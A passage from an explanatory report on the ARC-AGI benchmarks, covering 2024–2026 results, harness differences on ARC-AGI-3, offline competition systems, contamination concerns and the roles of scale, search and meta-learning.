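CompressARC, described by Chollet and colleagues, has only 76,000 weights and does not train on other puzzles. It starts from random weights on each puzzle and uses gradient descent alone to search for the shortest description of the puzzle. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, at about 20 minutes each. TRM's design does not seem essential. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) merged its two states into one that mixes fast-changing and slow-changing parts,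 and beat TRM's published scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2.

### From 5% to nearly all the puzzles

The first big jump on ARC-AGI-1 came from OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before answering. In December 2024, it scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which weakens the comparison with GPT-4o. Chollet still said the result showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

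ARC-AGI-2 was hard for the same kind of model at first, and very hard for systems that had to run offline on limited hardware. The team NVARC won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the private set, using test-time training and a large amount of synthetic practice data. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*; EconoTimes, 2026, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*). Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the competition's Grand Prize.

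Models that run on their developers' servers had reached that level earlier. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists these scores, in per cent, among others:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
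| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

The last column shows the steepest rise, from 7.8% to almost 100% in two months. Part of that rise comes from a change in how ARC Prize ran the test.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the demonstrations with an unfamiliar game on a grid. The player receives no instructions and, as in meta-reinforcement learning, has to collect its own evidence, finding out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. Later levels build on earlier ones and count for more. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), each level's weight is proportional to its number, so the sixth level counts six times as much as the first.

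A language model plays through a harness, the software that shows it each grid, passes on its actions and decides what remains in its input from one move to the next. ARC Prize has a Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second one, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the semi-private scores of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, under both harnesses:

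| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (saved notes) | Provider Adapter (reasoning kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning per move helped Astra a lot when it lost most of its reasoning after each move, but made almost no difference when it kept that reasoning. Keeping the reasoning also reduced the cost of the whole test from between $26,000 and $48,000 to between $17,000 and $19,000. With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so people no longer do better on this test.

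OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the effect using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. When the history grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

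The results table therefore mixes harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, scores still rise from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and, according to Faisal, to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the models themselves have improved a lot. Which harness is fairer depends on the question. People remember their own reasoning while they play, so a model that loses its reasoning is at an artificial disadvantage. But the Standard harness treats all developers' models alike, and outsiders can read its saved notes but not the state that the Provider Adapter carries over.

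### What changes during a test

Test-time training stores what it learns about a puzzle in the weights. When GPT-6 Astra plays a game, its weights stay fixed, and everything it learns about the game is in its context, the text and stored reasoning it can draw on. Astra resembles RL² in this respect, and the gap between the harnesses shows how much of the adaptation depends on what the context keeps. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state and plan.

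Software around the model can handle part of this work. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had a memory and a place to run code, where it could build a working simulation of the game. It had to submit each batch of actions with a prediction of the result, so each batch also tested its theory of the rules. Its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 85.1% without any change to its weights. The public games are the weaker test, though, because developers can adjust their software to them.

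*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an offline system that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. It uses an open language model with 176 billion weights. For the puzzles, several agents independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent inspects and revises the results. For the games, each agent tries short sequences of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. These files remain available when the agent's context fills up and it has to start a new context. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games.

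A network with fixed weights can adapt to new games by taking notes and running code, and a system of this type ranked near the top in 2026. The best entries of 2024 and 2025 relied on training weights for each puzzle. The change may be partly because the open models available for offline use are now much stronger. Test-time training also needs examples with known answers, which players of a new game don't have in advance.

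### How new the tasks are

Each ARC puzzle has a rule that no earlier puzzle has, but not all of its parts are new. Chollet and colleagues designed the public training puzzles to expose solvers to all the Core Knowledge that the hidden ones require. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, considers it an advantage of the benchmark that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the training puzzles and the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles. After an hour and a half of training on one consumer graphics card, it solved 44% of the evaluation puzzles.

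On this view, the hidden puzzles are closer to new samples from a familiar distribution than to tasks outside it. The question is hard to settle because nobody can write down the distribution from which people invent puzzles. The drop in scores between the two puzzle sets is some evidence against this view. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format and principles as ARC-AGI-1 but more complex tasks, and VARC's score fell from 54.5% on the first set to 8.3% on the second, while TRM's fell from 44.6% to 7.8%. For these small networks, more complex combinations of known concepts were a severe shift, much as longer instructions were for Lake and Baroni's network.

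Developers can also narrow the distance between training and test tasks by generating their own puzzles, as NVARC and Akyürek and colleagues did in large numbers. A hidden test set prevents a model from memorising the test puzzles, but the model can still train on thousands of similar ones, until the hidden puzzles fall within the range of its training tasks. Similarly, CLIP did well on drawings mainly because it had trained on drawings.

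Chollet and colleagues argue that the reasoning ability of 2025's leading models remains tied to how well their training covers a subject, and that this has led to new forms of benchmark contamination. One sign, according to the summary of the foundation's analysis in *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), is that models used ARC's colours correctly although the prompt contained only numbers and did not say which colour each one stood for. The models must therefore have met ARC material in training. This shows that the format was no longer new to them, but not that they had seen the hidden puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* also reports that AI companies were tuning their systems to ARC's logic.

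The 91.25% score, measured on the private set, is better protected against leaks than the scores of commercial models, which were measured on the semi-private set. The objection about similar puzzles still applies, since offline systems can also start from models trained on such puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 was a fresh test in this respect when it appeared in March 2026, and some models that did well on the puzzles did very badly on it. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at the puzzles evidently does not carry over automatically to games with unknown rules, although the harness may explain part of such gaps. Developers have since been able to imitate the 25 public games, and the leading companies have not made public how much they trained on similar ones. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal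 reports that it will test whether systems can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### Scale, search, reinforcement learning or meta-learning

Some of the progress comes from larger models. In experiments by Akyürek and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 36% of the 80 puzzles without test-time training, more than the smallest model solved with test-time training.

Search also explains part of the progress on ARC. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver with no neural network that searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations, guided by hand-written detectors for Core Knowledge concepts. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each, and a combination with NVARC's 2025 system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.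 Search also helps large models. In late 2025, software from the company Poetiq, which makes a model revise its answers repeatedly, raised Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to isolate. Developers use it to train models to reason at length, but they have not published ARC results for the same model with and without it. Frieder used weights trained by reinforcement learning in one selected submission for each competition, and credits the results to many complementary design and training choices.

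Meta-learning in the narrow sense, with an outer loop that rewards good results after adaptation, did not clearly contribute to these scores. Test-time training is ordinary fine-tuning, and the best offline system that Frieder describes does not change its weights during a game. But much of the approach fits the wider definition, which is training over many tasks so that a model learns how to adapt. Before testing, Akyürek and colleagues trained their models on many generated puzzles, each with demonstrations in the input. Networks trained from scratch also learn from many puzzles. Faisal reports that one with 76 million weights scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, higher than the 2025 winner's score on the private set.

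Training a large model by reinforcement learning on many different problems could have a similar effect because, as in RL²'s training, the model would earn more reward by using the early part of a long attempt to improve the later part. Testing this explanation would require training a leading model on equally many problems that do not reward adaptation within an attempt, and no developer has published such a control.
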